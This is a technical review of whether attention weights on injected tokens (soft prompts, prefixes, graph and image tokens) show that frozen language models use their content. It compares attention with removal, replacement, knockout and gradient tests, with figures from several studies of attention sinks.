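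The formula also gives a change of zero when the average injected value vector equals $\tilde{o}$, so the head's output can stay the same even if 90% of its attention goes to the injected embeddings.

These equations describe one head with its inputs held fixed. In the first layer, $\tilde{o}$ is also what the head would output without the injected tokens, provided that removing them does not change the distances between the remaining tokens. In later layers, the ordinary tokens may already carry information from the injected ones, so $\tilde{o}$ can contain some of the injected content.

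### Measuring contributions as well as weights

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual way to include the value vectors. They passed each token's vector $x$ through a head's value and output matrices to get a vector $f(x)$, multiplied it by the attention weight $\alpha$, and measured the length of the result, $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$.

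Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT-base, an older model that reads text in both directions, using 992 Wikipedia passages and no further training. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment, but that changing these weights has little effect on its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the separator's transformed vectors were generally short, so it contributed little despite its weight.

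The lengths also tended to offset the weights:

| Token | Rank correlation between weight and length of transformed vector |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Token that opens every input | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

For most words, then, the length of the transformed vector did not systematically offset or reinforce the attention weight. The standard deviation of the lengths within a head still averaged 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head the longest transformed vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

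BERT also appeared to control the influence of common words through the length of their transformed vectors rather than through their attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while word frequency had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06).

Current language models show a similar pattern. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* describes how a head with little useful information to pass on can place most of its attention on tokens with small value vectors and so add little to the residual stream. Injected tokens that receive high attention could serve the same purpose.

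For a group of injected tokens, the best version of the measure adds the weighted vectors together before taking the length:

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_j f(x_j)\Big\rVert$$

Summing the injected tokens' attention-weighted value vectors before taking the length accounts for cancellation between tokens, which adding their individual lengths would miss. Dividing this length by the same measure for the ordinary tokens compares how much each group contributes to the head's output. The calculation requires the value vectors as well as the attention weights, but no second run of the model.

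This measure would rank heads A and B correctly if the output matrix treated their value vectors alike. But it records only the size of a contribution, so it doesn't test whether the model uses it. A large vector in one direction may have no effect on later layers, while a small one in another direction may have a strong effect.

### What a prefix cannot change within a layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that within a single attention layer, injected tokens cannot change which ordinary tokens attend to each other. They mainly study *prefix-tuning*, a method related to soft prompting that trains separate injected vectors for every layer and leaves the model's weights frozen.

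The proof follows from the softmax. An injected vector adds a term to the denominator, but does not alter the exponentials of the other tokens. Every other weight therefore shrinks by the same factor:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{\text{with prefix}}=\alpha_{ij}\,(1-w_i)$$

Suppose three words receive 60%, 30% and 10% of a head's attention. If a prefix then takes half the attention, the words receive 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second and six times as much as the third.

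A single prefix vector always contributes the same direction to the attention output, and the text can change only the size of that contribution. Several prefix vectors allow more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly use this freedom, since the division of attention among the prefix vectors stayed nearly constant across inputs.

A fixed contribution to the attention output can still be very effective. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, four-head transformer on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. They then froze the model and trained a single prefix vector per task, which raised accuracy to between 90% and 98%.

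This result shows that the attention test can miss differences in what a prefix contributes. The model has only one attention layer, so for a given input the prefix cannot have changed the relative attention among the digits. An ascending and a descending prefix could even receive exactly the same attention mass and produce opposite answers, because the difference between them can lie entirely in their value vectors.

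Trained prefixes failed on tasks that required a new attention pattern. A one-head model trained only to sort in ascending order was correct 91% of the time. After full retraining on descending order it reached 85%, but with frozen weights and a trained prefix it scored 0%. With a prefix, a deeper model trained on the four tasks combined two of them, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. It scored only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurred.

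The theorem, known in the literature as a limit on prompting, applies only when the vectors of the ordinary tokens are fixed. But a prefix at one layer changes those vectors, and the next layer computes new queries and keys from them. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. The prefix added terms to the second layer's scores, including one that depends on the token being attended to and can therefore raise one token's score relative to another's. The prefix could not change the matrix the layer uses to compare queries with keys.

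The same analysis applies to soft prompts at the start of the input. It may not apply to those placed after the text, because the text influences their vectors from the first layer on, so they no longer contribute a fixed direction. *From Noise to Diversity* places its random vectors after the prompt, so this exception covers them.

The experiments that show failures also used very small models. Petrov and colleagues later proved that a frozen transformer with specially chosen weights can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function when given a suitable prefix. The theorem on relative attention is exact, but it does not establish how much a prefix can achieve in a large pretrained model.

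### When the attention mass is always 1

In all the examples so far, injected and ordinary tokens share one softmax. In *TokenMem*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the injected tokens their own softmax. They wanted a frozen language model to follow a supplied passage even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. They suspected that in ordinary prompting the passage has too little influence because it competes for attention with the rest of the input.

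TokenMem first runs the passage through the frozen model on its own and saves the resulting vectors at every layer. When the model answers a question, each layer does its usual work and then performs a second attention step over the saved vectors alone. A trained matrix $W_\beta$ controls how much of the result enters the residual stream:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\tilde{h}+W_\beta\,\text{CrossAttn}(\tilde{h},m)$$

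In this equation, $\tilde{h}$ is the layer's usual output and $m$ is the saved vectors. The matrices contain about 3 to 7 million trained parameters in total, and the original weights stay frozen.

The second softmax covers only the passage, so its weights always add up to 1. The attention mass on the passage is therefore 100% whether the passage is relevant, irrelevant, or made of random vectors. It is also 100% at the start of training, when every entry of $W_\beta$ is zero and the passage has no effect.

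The training results show how uninformative the figure is. Yu and colleagues trained the matrices in two phases, first on news questions whose answers were in the passage, and then on a mixture that included passages with false statements. They measured *compliance*, the share of questions on which the model gave the answer supported by a false passage. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

| Training | Attention mass on the passage | Accuracy on news questions | Compliance, science | Compliance, medicine |
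|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 100% | 81.2% | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Both phases | 100% | 90.2% | 40.2% | 61.5% |

After the first phase, the passages helped the model on news questions, since it scored only 49.1% without them. The model almost always rejected the false science passages. The attention mass was the same throughout, so it did not indicate whether a passage changed the answer.

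The results also weaken the explanation that motivated the design. Separate attention removed the competition, but compliance stayed low until the researchers trained for it. After both training phases, Qwen3-8B complied more often than it did with the passage in an ordinary prompt (40.2% against 19.4% on science). That comparison does not isolate the effect of the separate softmax, because the ordinary prompts involved no training and contained passages compressed to 64 tokens, while TokenMem's passages could have up to 256.

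Yu and colleagues measured the length of what $W_\beta$ added to the residual stream, divided by the length of $\tilde{h}$, rather than attention mass. This ratio is more useful because it can be zero even when the attention mass is 1. In Qwen3-8B, it was higher for false passages than for true ones in 31 of 36 layers. They calculated this from the 100 pairs of passages with the largest difference in activation, so the ratio probably differs less for typical pairs.

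## Testing use by removing, replacing or masking injected tokens

Attention mass is measured in a single run of the model, so it can't show what the model would have produced from a different vector. Researchers can test this directly by intervening on the injected tokens and running the model again. But most interventions change more than one thing, so researchers can easily mistake an effect of the extra token position for an effect of the vector's content.

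Three runs are enough to tell the two effects apart. Let $T$ be the accuracy with the true injected vectors, $R$ the accuracy with replacement vectors in the same slots, and $A$ the accuracy with the slots absent. Then

$$T-A=(T-R)+(R-A)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of the slots. For the gated graph tokens of Farazi and colleagues described earlier (frozen weights plus trained LoRA), replacing the tokens with zeros gives a content effect of +0.3 points and a slot effect of −3.3 points. The split depends on the choice of replacement, because no vector is completely neutral.

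### The interventions

| Intervention | What it isolates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Absent slots | Whether the injection as a whole helps or hurts | Also frees the attention the slots absorbed and can change the distances between other tokens |
| Zeroed slots | Content, compared with an empty slot | A zero vector is unusual and can still draw attention |
| Random vectors of matched length | Content, compared with a filled slot | Random vectors have effects of their own, which vary from draw to draw |
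| Vectors from another example | Information specific to this example | The other example may support the same answer |
| Shuffled order | The order of the vectors | The model may read them as an unordered set |
| Shuffled coordinates | Direction, with length unchanged | The new direction may itself disrupt the model |
| Attention knockout | One route from the slots to chosen positions | Information can take another route |
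| Gradients | The effect of a very small change | A larger change may act differently |
| Disruptive vector | Whether the slots can affect the output at all | Doesn't show sensitivity to ordinary differences |

Removing the injected tokens sometimes means removing text as well. When *From Noise to Diversity* places random vectors inside a prompt, it also adds a passage telling the model that the special tokens may contain useful reasoning and that it can ignore them if they don't. Comparing this prompt with the plain one therefore measures the combined effect of the passage and the vectors.

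Zeroed slots can be more familiar to an adapted model than absent ones. Farazi and colleagues trained some of their adapters with the graph tokens set to zero at random half the time, whereas a strictly frozen model would not have been trained with zeroed slots.

Random replacements should have the same norm as the vectors they replace; otherwise the test changes both norm and content. *From Noise to Diversity* instead matches its random vectors to the model's embedding table, so their norms may differ from those of trained soft prompts. This probably mattered little in its main experiments. A frozen Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct scored between 73.5% and 74.3% on MATH-500 with random vectors of a quarter to four times the usual norm.

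Injected image tokens differ from input to input, so a researcher can replace them with tokens from another example. If a question asks for the colour of a car, the researcher can swap in the tokens of a photograph showing a car of another colour and check whether the answer changes to match. A soft prompt is usually the same for every input, so its replacement has to come from another task. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes a suitable case, in which ten trained soft tokens before a list of integers make a frozen Qwen3-VL-2B give either the sum or the product. There is no written instruction, so only the soft tokens indicate which operation to perform. If the model reads them, exchanging the sum prompt for the product prompt should change its answer for 3 and 4 from 7 to 12.

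### Blocking attention and taking gradients

An attention knockout sets the scores between chosen queries and keys to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their attention weights zero and scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. In the notation of the previous section, blocking attention to the injected tokens changes the head's output from $o$ to $\tilde{o}$, its output when only the ordinary tokens receive attention.

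A knockout therefore removes both the injected content and the slot's share of attention, so it would change the output even of head A in that section, whose injected value vectors were negligible. Preventing all other positions from attending to the slots in every layer is close to removing the slots, except that the spacing between the other tokens stays the same. Blocking attention in only some layers can leave in place content that ordinary tokens picked up from the slots in earlier layers.

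A gradient measures how fast a chosen output changes as the injected vector changes. Computing it takes one backward pass and requires no replacement vector, but it describes only very small changes. In Farazi and colleagues' gated tokens without length correction, normalization amplifies a token's effect about 316-fold when the gate is exactly zero, but the amplification drops sharply once the gate passes about 0.003. A gradient taken at zero would therefore badly overestimate the effect of opening the gate further.

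The result also depends on which output the researcher differentiates. Farazi and colleagues measured the gradient through the gate of one adapted LLaVA model on 120 pairs of captions. The average gradient was 2.4 standard errors from zero for the loss on a single caption, but only 0.2 for the difference between the right and wrong captions. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that the graph tokens helped the model choose between captions.

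### A procedure for separating slot and content

1. Choose a task that requires information found only in the injected vectors, and confirm that the model does better with them than with the slots absent.
2. Replace the vectors with several random draws of matched length. If they vary by input, also try vectors from examples with a different correct answer.
3. Compare individual answers as well as accuracy, and check how often two random draws disagree with each other.
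4. If the replacement changes nothing, insert a disruptive vector.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| True and replacement vectors give different outputs | The model uses the content |
| They give the same outputs, which differ from those with absent slots | The slots have an effect, but the test finds no use of their content |
| All three agree, but a disruptive vector changes the output | The slots can affect the output, but the test finds no effect of these vectors |
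| Even a disruptive vector changes nothing | The model ignores the slots, or the test can't detect their effect |

The third step matters because gains and losses can cancel. Farazi and colleagues tested one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with trained LoRA and found 50.5% accuracy on relational questions with zeroed tokens and 50.6% with the true ones, yet 9.7% of the answers changed. The model used the content by the definition adopted here, though its accuracy barely improved. Random vectors might have changed as many answers, so attributing the changes to information about the image requires a comparison with them.

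### Replacing trained soft prompts with random vectors

*From Noise to Diversity* applied several of these tests to three methods for improving mathematical reasoning. TTSV prepends 20 trained vectors to the prompt. LTPO optimizes eight vectors separately for each problem, and SoftCoT uses a trained projection to produce four vectors from the output of an assistant model. The model that solves the problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, stays frozen in all three.

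The researchers replaced every trained vector with a random one, keeping the number and position of the slots. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 over three seeds. The model scored 73.00% without any injected vectors.

| Method | Trained vectors | Random vectors | Trained minus random | Trained minus no vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSV | 72.33% | 75.13% | −2.80 | −0.67 |
| LTPO | 74.07% | 73.80% | +0.27 | +1.07 |
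| SoftCoT | 72.87% | 73.67% | −0.80 | −0.13 |

Shuffling the coordinates within each trained vector had no consistent effect either. TTSV fell slightly to 71.93%, LTPO stayed almost level at 74.00%, and SoftCoT rose to 74.80%.

The researchers retrained TTSV and SoftCoT with a learning rate 1,000 times higher to check whether the model was insensitive to the slots. The overtrained TTSV vectors cut accuracy to 4.20%. SoftCoT's accuracy fell to 30.60%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across seeds. These results show that vectors in the slots can affect the output, but not how well the test would detect a difference subtler than the one these extreme vectors produced.

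*From Noise to Diversity* concludes that the gains from soft prompts in these settings come mainly from injection itself rather than from learned content. But the trained vectors improved performance little, if at all. Only LTPO beat the model without injected vectors, by about five problems out of 500, and the other two methods did slightly worse than that baseline. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, all three scored below the 85.29% that the model reached alone. The experiment shows that training these vectors brought no measurable advantage over random ones. A soft prompt that greatly improves performance might lose that gain if random vectors replaced it.

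There was some sign that the vectors' content matters in the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, also frozen. On MATH-500, replacing the trained vectors with random ones lowered TTSV's accuracy by 1.47 points from 83.60% and SoftCoT's by 1.14 points from 83.67%, while LTPO's stayed at 82.87%. Both drops were well above the variation between seeds, which was at most 0.43 points for those methods. However, shuffling the coordinates of SoftCoT's vectors did not lower its accuracy, so its drop with random vectors may come from a change in the vectors' length rather than the loss of a learned direction. The researchers did not test overtrained vectors on this model.

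Equal accuracy also does not mean that the model ignored the vectors. In a separate test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 74.12% accuracy over five random draws of the vectors, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points. The model always chose its most probable next token, so only the vectors differed between runs. Its answers therefore depended on the vectors' content, even though the vectors held no information about the problems.

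### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers compared attention with interventions before current language models existed. The 2019 dispute concerned text classifiers and question-answering models with far simpler attention, mostly a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network that reads text word by word. Researchers trained these models for each task instead of keeping them frozen, and the models had no injected tokens.

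Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. They then shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text and often found little change in the output, even when one word originally had a large weight.

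Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but it gave the same prediction when they moved the attention to "was". They concluded that a map of attention weights can't establish why a model made its prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items at the attention layer by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Without rescaling, the output would have shrunk towards zero in a way that did not occur in the classifier's training. They first compared removing a document's most-attended sentence with removing a random one. Removing the most-attended sentence usually had the larger effect, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the predicted class.

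They also removed items in order of importance, ranked by either attention or gradient, until the prediction changed. In every model with an encoder (a network that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace found a similar pattern on IMDb, where the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 when the encoder processed each word separately.

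Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text independently, without requiring that any trained model could produce them. An alternative explanation also doesn't make the original one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

- **Uniform weights.** They trained models with equal attention to every word. On AG News, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the task barely needed attention and could not show whether attention explains anything.
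- **Random seeds.** They retrained the same model from different starting points to measure how much attention varies anyway.
- **A simpler model.** They gave the attention weights to a network that processes each word separately. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with uniform ones.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while attending differently. On IMDb it succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.905. But the simpler network scored only 0.700 when it used the adversary's weights.

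Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can reach the same predictions with different attention, and they warned against treating attention as the only faithful account of a decision. But they disputed the inference that attention is therefore meaningless. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the trained adversary on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the adversary failed to produce different attention on these tasks.

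Two points also apply to injected tokens. First, a task that can be solved without a component can't show whether the model uses that component, as both the uniform-weights test and the 73.00% baseline above revealed. Second, attention is a less reliable guide to influence once earlier layers have mixed information between positions, so in a decoder-only model, attention to a slot can understate its influence.

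### Attention by layer and by head

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) found that attention can be a fair guide to which layers matter but a poor guide to which heads do. They studied a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned. Laya is a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses among several options, each with a name and a description. A marker token stands before each option, and the model computes the option's score at that marker. The researchers measured attention from the markers to the words of the option names. These markers were trained tokens rather than vectors injected into a frozen model.

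They moved each name to another option's description and counted how often the model followed the name instead of the description. It followed the name on 66.9% of 320 such questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%. Blocking attention to the question, the other options or the text changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window, so the drop to 16.2% didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

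Khan and colleagues then compared these effects with attention mass. Across 13 windows of four layers, the rank correlation between attention to the names and the effect of blocking it was 0.73. The windows overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent measurements. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention to the names and the effect of disabling the head was 0.01.

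The two comparisons used different interventions. For the layers, the researchers blocked only attention to the names, but for the heads they replaced each head's entire output with its average, which also removed everything else the head did. Many heads also seem to contribute, since disabling any one of them lowered the rate by at most 8.8 points. Disabling a head that reads the names may have little effect if other heads read them too. The result is a good reason not to identify important heads by their attention, but the heads with high attention may still read the names.

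The same experiments show how a removal test can fail to detect use. When names and descriptions agreed, blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.0%, because the descriptions supported the same answer. Another version of the model, trained with scrambled names, followed the name on only 11.2% of questions where the name and description conflicted. Blocking attention to the descriptions in the same layers raised this to 55.9%, so the model was still reading the names but giving the descriptions more influence. Similarly, if a prompt describes a photograph in words, removing the image tokens may leave the answer unchanged. A photograph that contradicts the description is a better test, though the model may still read the image and follow the text.

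## High attention on tokens whose content is not used

At every query, a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no visible token is relevant to what the head does. For example, a hypothetical head that copies colour words might have 100 visible tokens at a query, none of them a colour word. If every token had a score of 0, each would receive 1% of the attention, and the head would add the average of 100 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token instead had a score of 8 and a value vector close to zero, it would receive 96.8% of the attention, and the irrelevant content would shrink to about 3% of its former size. If a colour word with a score of 12 then appeared, it would receive 98% of the attention, and the first token would receive less than 2%.

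The first token in this example is an attention sink, and attending to it effectively turns the head off. Real models also attend heavily to such sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured the main text sink in seven vision-language models whose layers can all attend to the whole input. This sink received 49% to 77% of the attention from the question's tokens. It is the first token in models built on Qwen3 or Mistral, and a newline in the system prompt in the one built on Qwen2.5.

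An injected token can play the same role if its key matches most queries and its value vector is short, which limits how much it can add to the head's output, whatever its attention weight. The high attention it receives then has nothing to do with the image, graph or text it was made from.

### Four slots in LLaVA-1.5-7B

In July 2026 Farazi and colleagues asked whether training would open a gate on an extra source of information, and whether the model would then use that information. The source was the graph of relations between image regions described earlier. They placed 36 regions per image in a hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies. Training pulled each region's vector into a cone belonging to any region that contained it, and pushed the vectors of separate regions apart. The system then picked four vectors, projected them to the width of the language model, multiplied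 them by the gate, and inserted them after the image tokens.

The gate started at zero, so every gated version began training with four zero vectors. Farazi and colleagues froze LLaVA's original weights, added LoRA to the query and value projections, and trained on 943,000 questions about 72,140 images.

The gate stayed mostly closed. In the LLaVA versions with injected tokens, its final strength was between −0.36 and +0.19, where 1 is fully open. It stayed within 0.02 of zero in 15 runs on Qwen2-VL-7B and three on InternVL3-8B. Farazi and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the tokens depend only on the image, so they are the same for a right and a wrong caption and provide little gradient for telling the two apart. The second is that the tokens can make the model's predictions worse.

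Several controls help to separate the graph from the slots:

- **A soft prompt.** Four trained vectors with no connection to the image pass through the same kind of gate.
- **A flat-space graph.** The relations go into ordinary space, without the geometric training losses.
- **No dropout.** Unlike the other main versions, this one trained without randomly zeroed tokens.
- **No length correction.** The graph tokens keep their original length before the gate.
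- **More LoRA.** Two runs adapt all seven linear projections in each layer instead of two.

The first table gives the attention on the four slots as a multiple of an even spread, averaged over all layers and 100 questions.

| Version | Zero vectors | Learned gate | Gate fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph tokens (base version) | 37.5 | 39.9 | 2.2 |
| Graph tokens, no dropout | 33.5 | 40.0 | 1.7 |
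| Flat-space graph | 36.1 | 35.9 | 9.6 |
| Soft prompt, first run | 36.8 | 37.7 | 2.1 |
| Soft prompt, second run | 35.5 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| Graph tokens, no length correction | 35.5 | 36.7 | 11.1 |
| LoRA on all projections, first run | 12.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| LoRA on all projections, second run | 16.3 | 17.7 | 2.0 |

In the base version, zero vectors drew 94% as much attention as the trained content did. The content therefore can't be what attracted it.

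The zero vectors become nonzero in LLaVA's first layer. There, a zero vector produces a zero query, so all its scores are 0 and it attends evenly to everything before it. This adds an average of the earlier tokens' value vectors to the slot, and the next layer can compute an ordinary key from the result. In the base version, the zeroed slots received 1.2% of the attention in the first layer and 28.0% in layer 8.

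The second table gives accuracy on 1,000 relational questions for the same versions.

| Version | No slots | Zero vectors | Learned gate | Gate fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph tokens (base version) | 53.2% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 53.3% |
| Graph tokens, no dropout | 53.4% | 50.5% | 50.6% | 53.1% |
| Flat-space graph | 53.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% | 50.7% |
| Soft prompt, first run | 53.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
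| Soft prompt, second run | 54.3% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| Graph tokens, no length correction | 54.3% | 50.7% | 44.0% | 12.2% |
| LoRA on all projections, first run | 54.9% | 54.5% | 54.2% | 55.1% |
| LoRA on all projections, second run | 54.2% | 54.3% | 54.6% | 53.6% |

The amount of attention on empty slots did not consistently match their effect on performance. The two versions with more LoRA gave empty slots less than half as much attention as the first six did. Empty slots lowered the score by 2 to 5 points in the first six versions and by almost nothing in those two. On the caption test, however, empty slots raised accuracy by similar amounts in both groups, by 1.7 to 3.0 points in the first six and by 1.8 and 2.4 points in the other two.

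Opening the gate fully in the base version cut attention from 39.9 to 2.2 times an even spread, but the content then raised accuracy by 3.4 points over zero vectors, compared with 0.3 points at the learned gate. Accuracy only returned to its level without any slots, so this was not a gain from the graph. On the caption test, accuracy with the fully open gate (77.5%) was also close to its level without slots (76.9%), while zero vectors gave 79.4%. Farazi and colleagues suggest that the empty slots act as a learned soft prompt, and that strong content cancels its effect.

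Without length correction and with the gate at its learned value, the content barely changed the attention (from 35.5 to 36.7), but it lowered relational accuracy by 6.7 points and changed 19.5% of the answers. The model was responding to the direction of the vectors. When Farazi and colleagues reversed the sign of the gate, which reversed that direction, accuracy rose to 53.5%. The gate's value was as misleading as the attention, since this version's gate was the closest to closed of the first six versions, at 0.005, but its effect was the largest.

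The unreversed content also raised accuracy on the caption test by 1.5 points. Farazi and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the two tests work. The caption test compares the probabilities of two captions that follow the same injected tokens, so a distortion common to both largely cancels. This cancellation does not occur when the model generates an answer.

Attention and use can also rise together. In a version with length correction but no gate, the injected content raised attention from 13.4 to 20.6 times an even spread and lowered accuracy on 2,000 questions of all types from 60.8% to 48.5%. But 20.6 is only about half the figure for the base version at its learned gate, where content made almost no difference, so ranking the two versions by attention would give the wrong order for how much they use the content.

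Farazi and colleagues call the slots a sink, but they did not report the length of the slots' value vectors, so it is unclear whether the slots add little to the output. Even if they do, they still do harm by taking attention away from the other tokens. Either that loss or something the slots contribute could explain the difference of 2 to 5 points. Most of the versions were also trained only once, although repeated runs of one set of matched configurations differed by only about 0.2 points.

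### From adapted models to strictly frozen ones

These results may not carry over to a model without LoRA. A new sink requires queries that match the slot's key and a value projection that makes the slot's contribution small, and the adapters changed both the query and value projections. Training also exposed the adapters to many nearly empty slots. The two runs with LoRA on all projections suggest that the strength of the sink depends on how the model is trained.

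Farazi and colleagues held the adapters fixed in one run and trained only the gating, but that run changed the attention scores between image patches and added no slots. The paper does not report a direct test, which would put four zero vectors into an unmodified LLaVA and measure the attention they receive.

Unfamiliar slots do not seem to become sinks automatically in a strictly frozen model, given the low scores of the random vectors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

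An injected vector could still become a sink without any training. Zhang, Martin and colleagues took four released vision-language models and, in one layer of each, replaced the keys of eight randomly chosen image tokens with the key of the text sink. Those tokens' share of the attention on the image rose from almost none to between 91% and 97%. Replacing their keys with random ones of the same length gave them at most 9%, after an adjustment for one model whose image keys all point away from the sink's.

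A frozen model would therefore probably treat an injected vector as a sink if its layers happened to turn that vector into a key close to the text sink's. Researchers can check this by computing the cosine between the two keys after subtracting the average key of the injected tokens. For image tokens, this measure separated sinks from non-sinks almost perfectly in all seven models that had strong sinks. The lengths of the residual-stream vector, the value and the key each failed to separate them in at least one model.

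### Image tokens that act as sinks

Researchers have studied sinks more closely among image tokens than among other injected vectors. They changed no weights, but the models they studied are not strictly frozen in the sense used here, because developers usually train the language model on images before release.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high attention to the same few image patches whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches were in the background. Their residual-stream vectors had very large values in the same few entries as the vector of the token that opens every text. Kang and colleagues used those entries to identify these sinks, then blocked attention from the text to them. Performance hardly changed, but it fell considerably when they instead blocked the same number of random image tokens.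 They needed this comparison because a model with 576 image tokens might tolerate the loss of any small group. The sinks' weighted value vectors were also shorter than those of other image tokens.

Whether high attention on image tokens is a sign of a sink depends largely on the layer. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) blocked attention to the 10% of image tokens that received the most. In the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this left accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, at 62.0%. In layers 9 to 15, it reduced accuracy from 61.95% to 54.09%, while blocking the least-attended 10% left accuracy at 61.93%. Attention in these middle layers was therefore a good guide to which tokens mattered.

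The early layers need some image token to attend to, but which one seems not to matter. When Fan and colleagues blocked attention from the text to all 576 image tokens in the first two layers, accuracy dropped to 57.41%. When they instead moved all of that attention to one arbitrarily chosen image token, accuracy returned to 61.98%. The second result suggests that these layers mainly needed a token to receive the attention. The first result alone could have been misread as evidence that they were gathering details of the image.

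In October 2026 Zhang, Martin and colleagues compared the attention on sinks with what the sinks added to the output. They used V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box marking each object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token. The sinks hardly depended on the question, since a generic prompt produced nearly the same set.

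The table covers the seven models with strong sinks, each measured at the layer where the sinks were strongest. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the attention outputs with and without the sinks' contribution.

| Model | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Length of sinks' contribution relative to the whole output | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 0.994 |
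| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 107% | 0.02 |

In the first four models, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the first range covers attention on the image alone, while the output also includes the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink took 74% of the question's attention. If it took as much at the layer in the table, the image sinks held at most 18% of all the attention, not far above the 11% of the output's length that they supplied.

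Two other results are better evidence that these sinks pass on little. The sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median image token's. Zhang, Martin and colleagues also edited the sinks' keys in every layer so that they no longer stood out in the direction of the text sink's key, without changing the queries or values. The text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, but accuracy changed by at most three points and at least 94% of answers stayed the same.

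The edit changed the attention map far more than the answers. Before the edit, the most-attended image token in Qwen3-VL-8B never lay on the object in question. Afterwards, it did in 47% of images, because the sinks no longer outranked the object, whose own attention had not increased.

Giving the object more attention does not necessarily help either. Kang and colleagues proposed moving attention from sinks to the other image tokens. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA from 62.0% to 63.5% when they applied it to selected heads, but left the model unable to answer at all when they applied it to every head. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues tried a similar method on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, attention to the object more than doubled in both models, but accuracy stayed flat.

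### The exception of Gemma-4

The three Gemma-4 models have image sinks with value vectors of ordinary length. At the layers in the table, the sinks' contribution was at least as long as the entire output. It can exceed 100% of the output's length because the other tokens' contributions partly cancel it. Removing the sinks from Gemma-4-E2B left an output almost at right angles to the original.

The difference seems to arise because most layers in Gemma-4 can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so a large image pushes the text sink out of reach. Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted within that stretch. The image's share of attention from the question fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before the image, now within reach, received 37–49%. The smaller image was also less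 detailed, so access to the earlier text may not account for the whole change.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4 reads its image sinks. The measurements show that the sinks supply much of these layers' output, but not what information the sinks carry. Editing the sinks' keys had little effect on the attention map, but it changed Gemma-4-12B's predicted probabilities more than any other model's and altered about 15% of its answers. Replacing the sinks with those from another photograph would test more directly whether their content matters.

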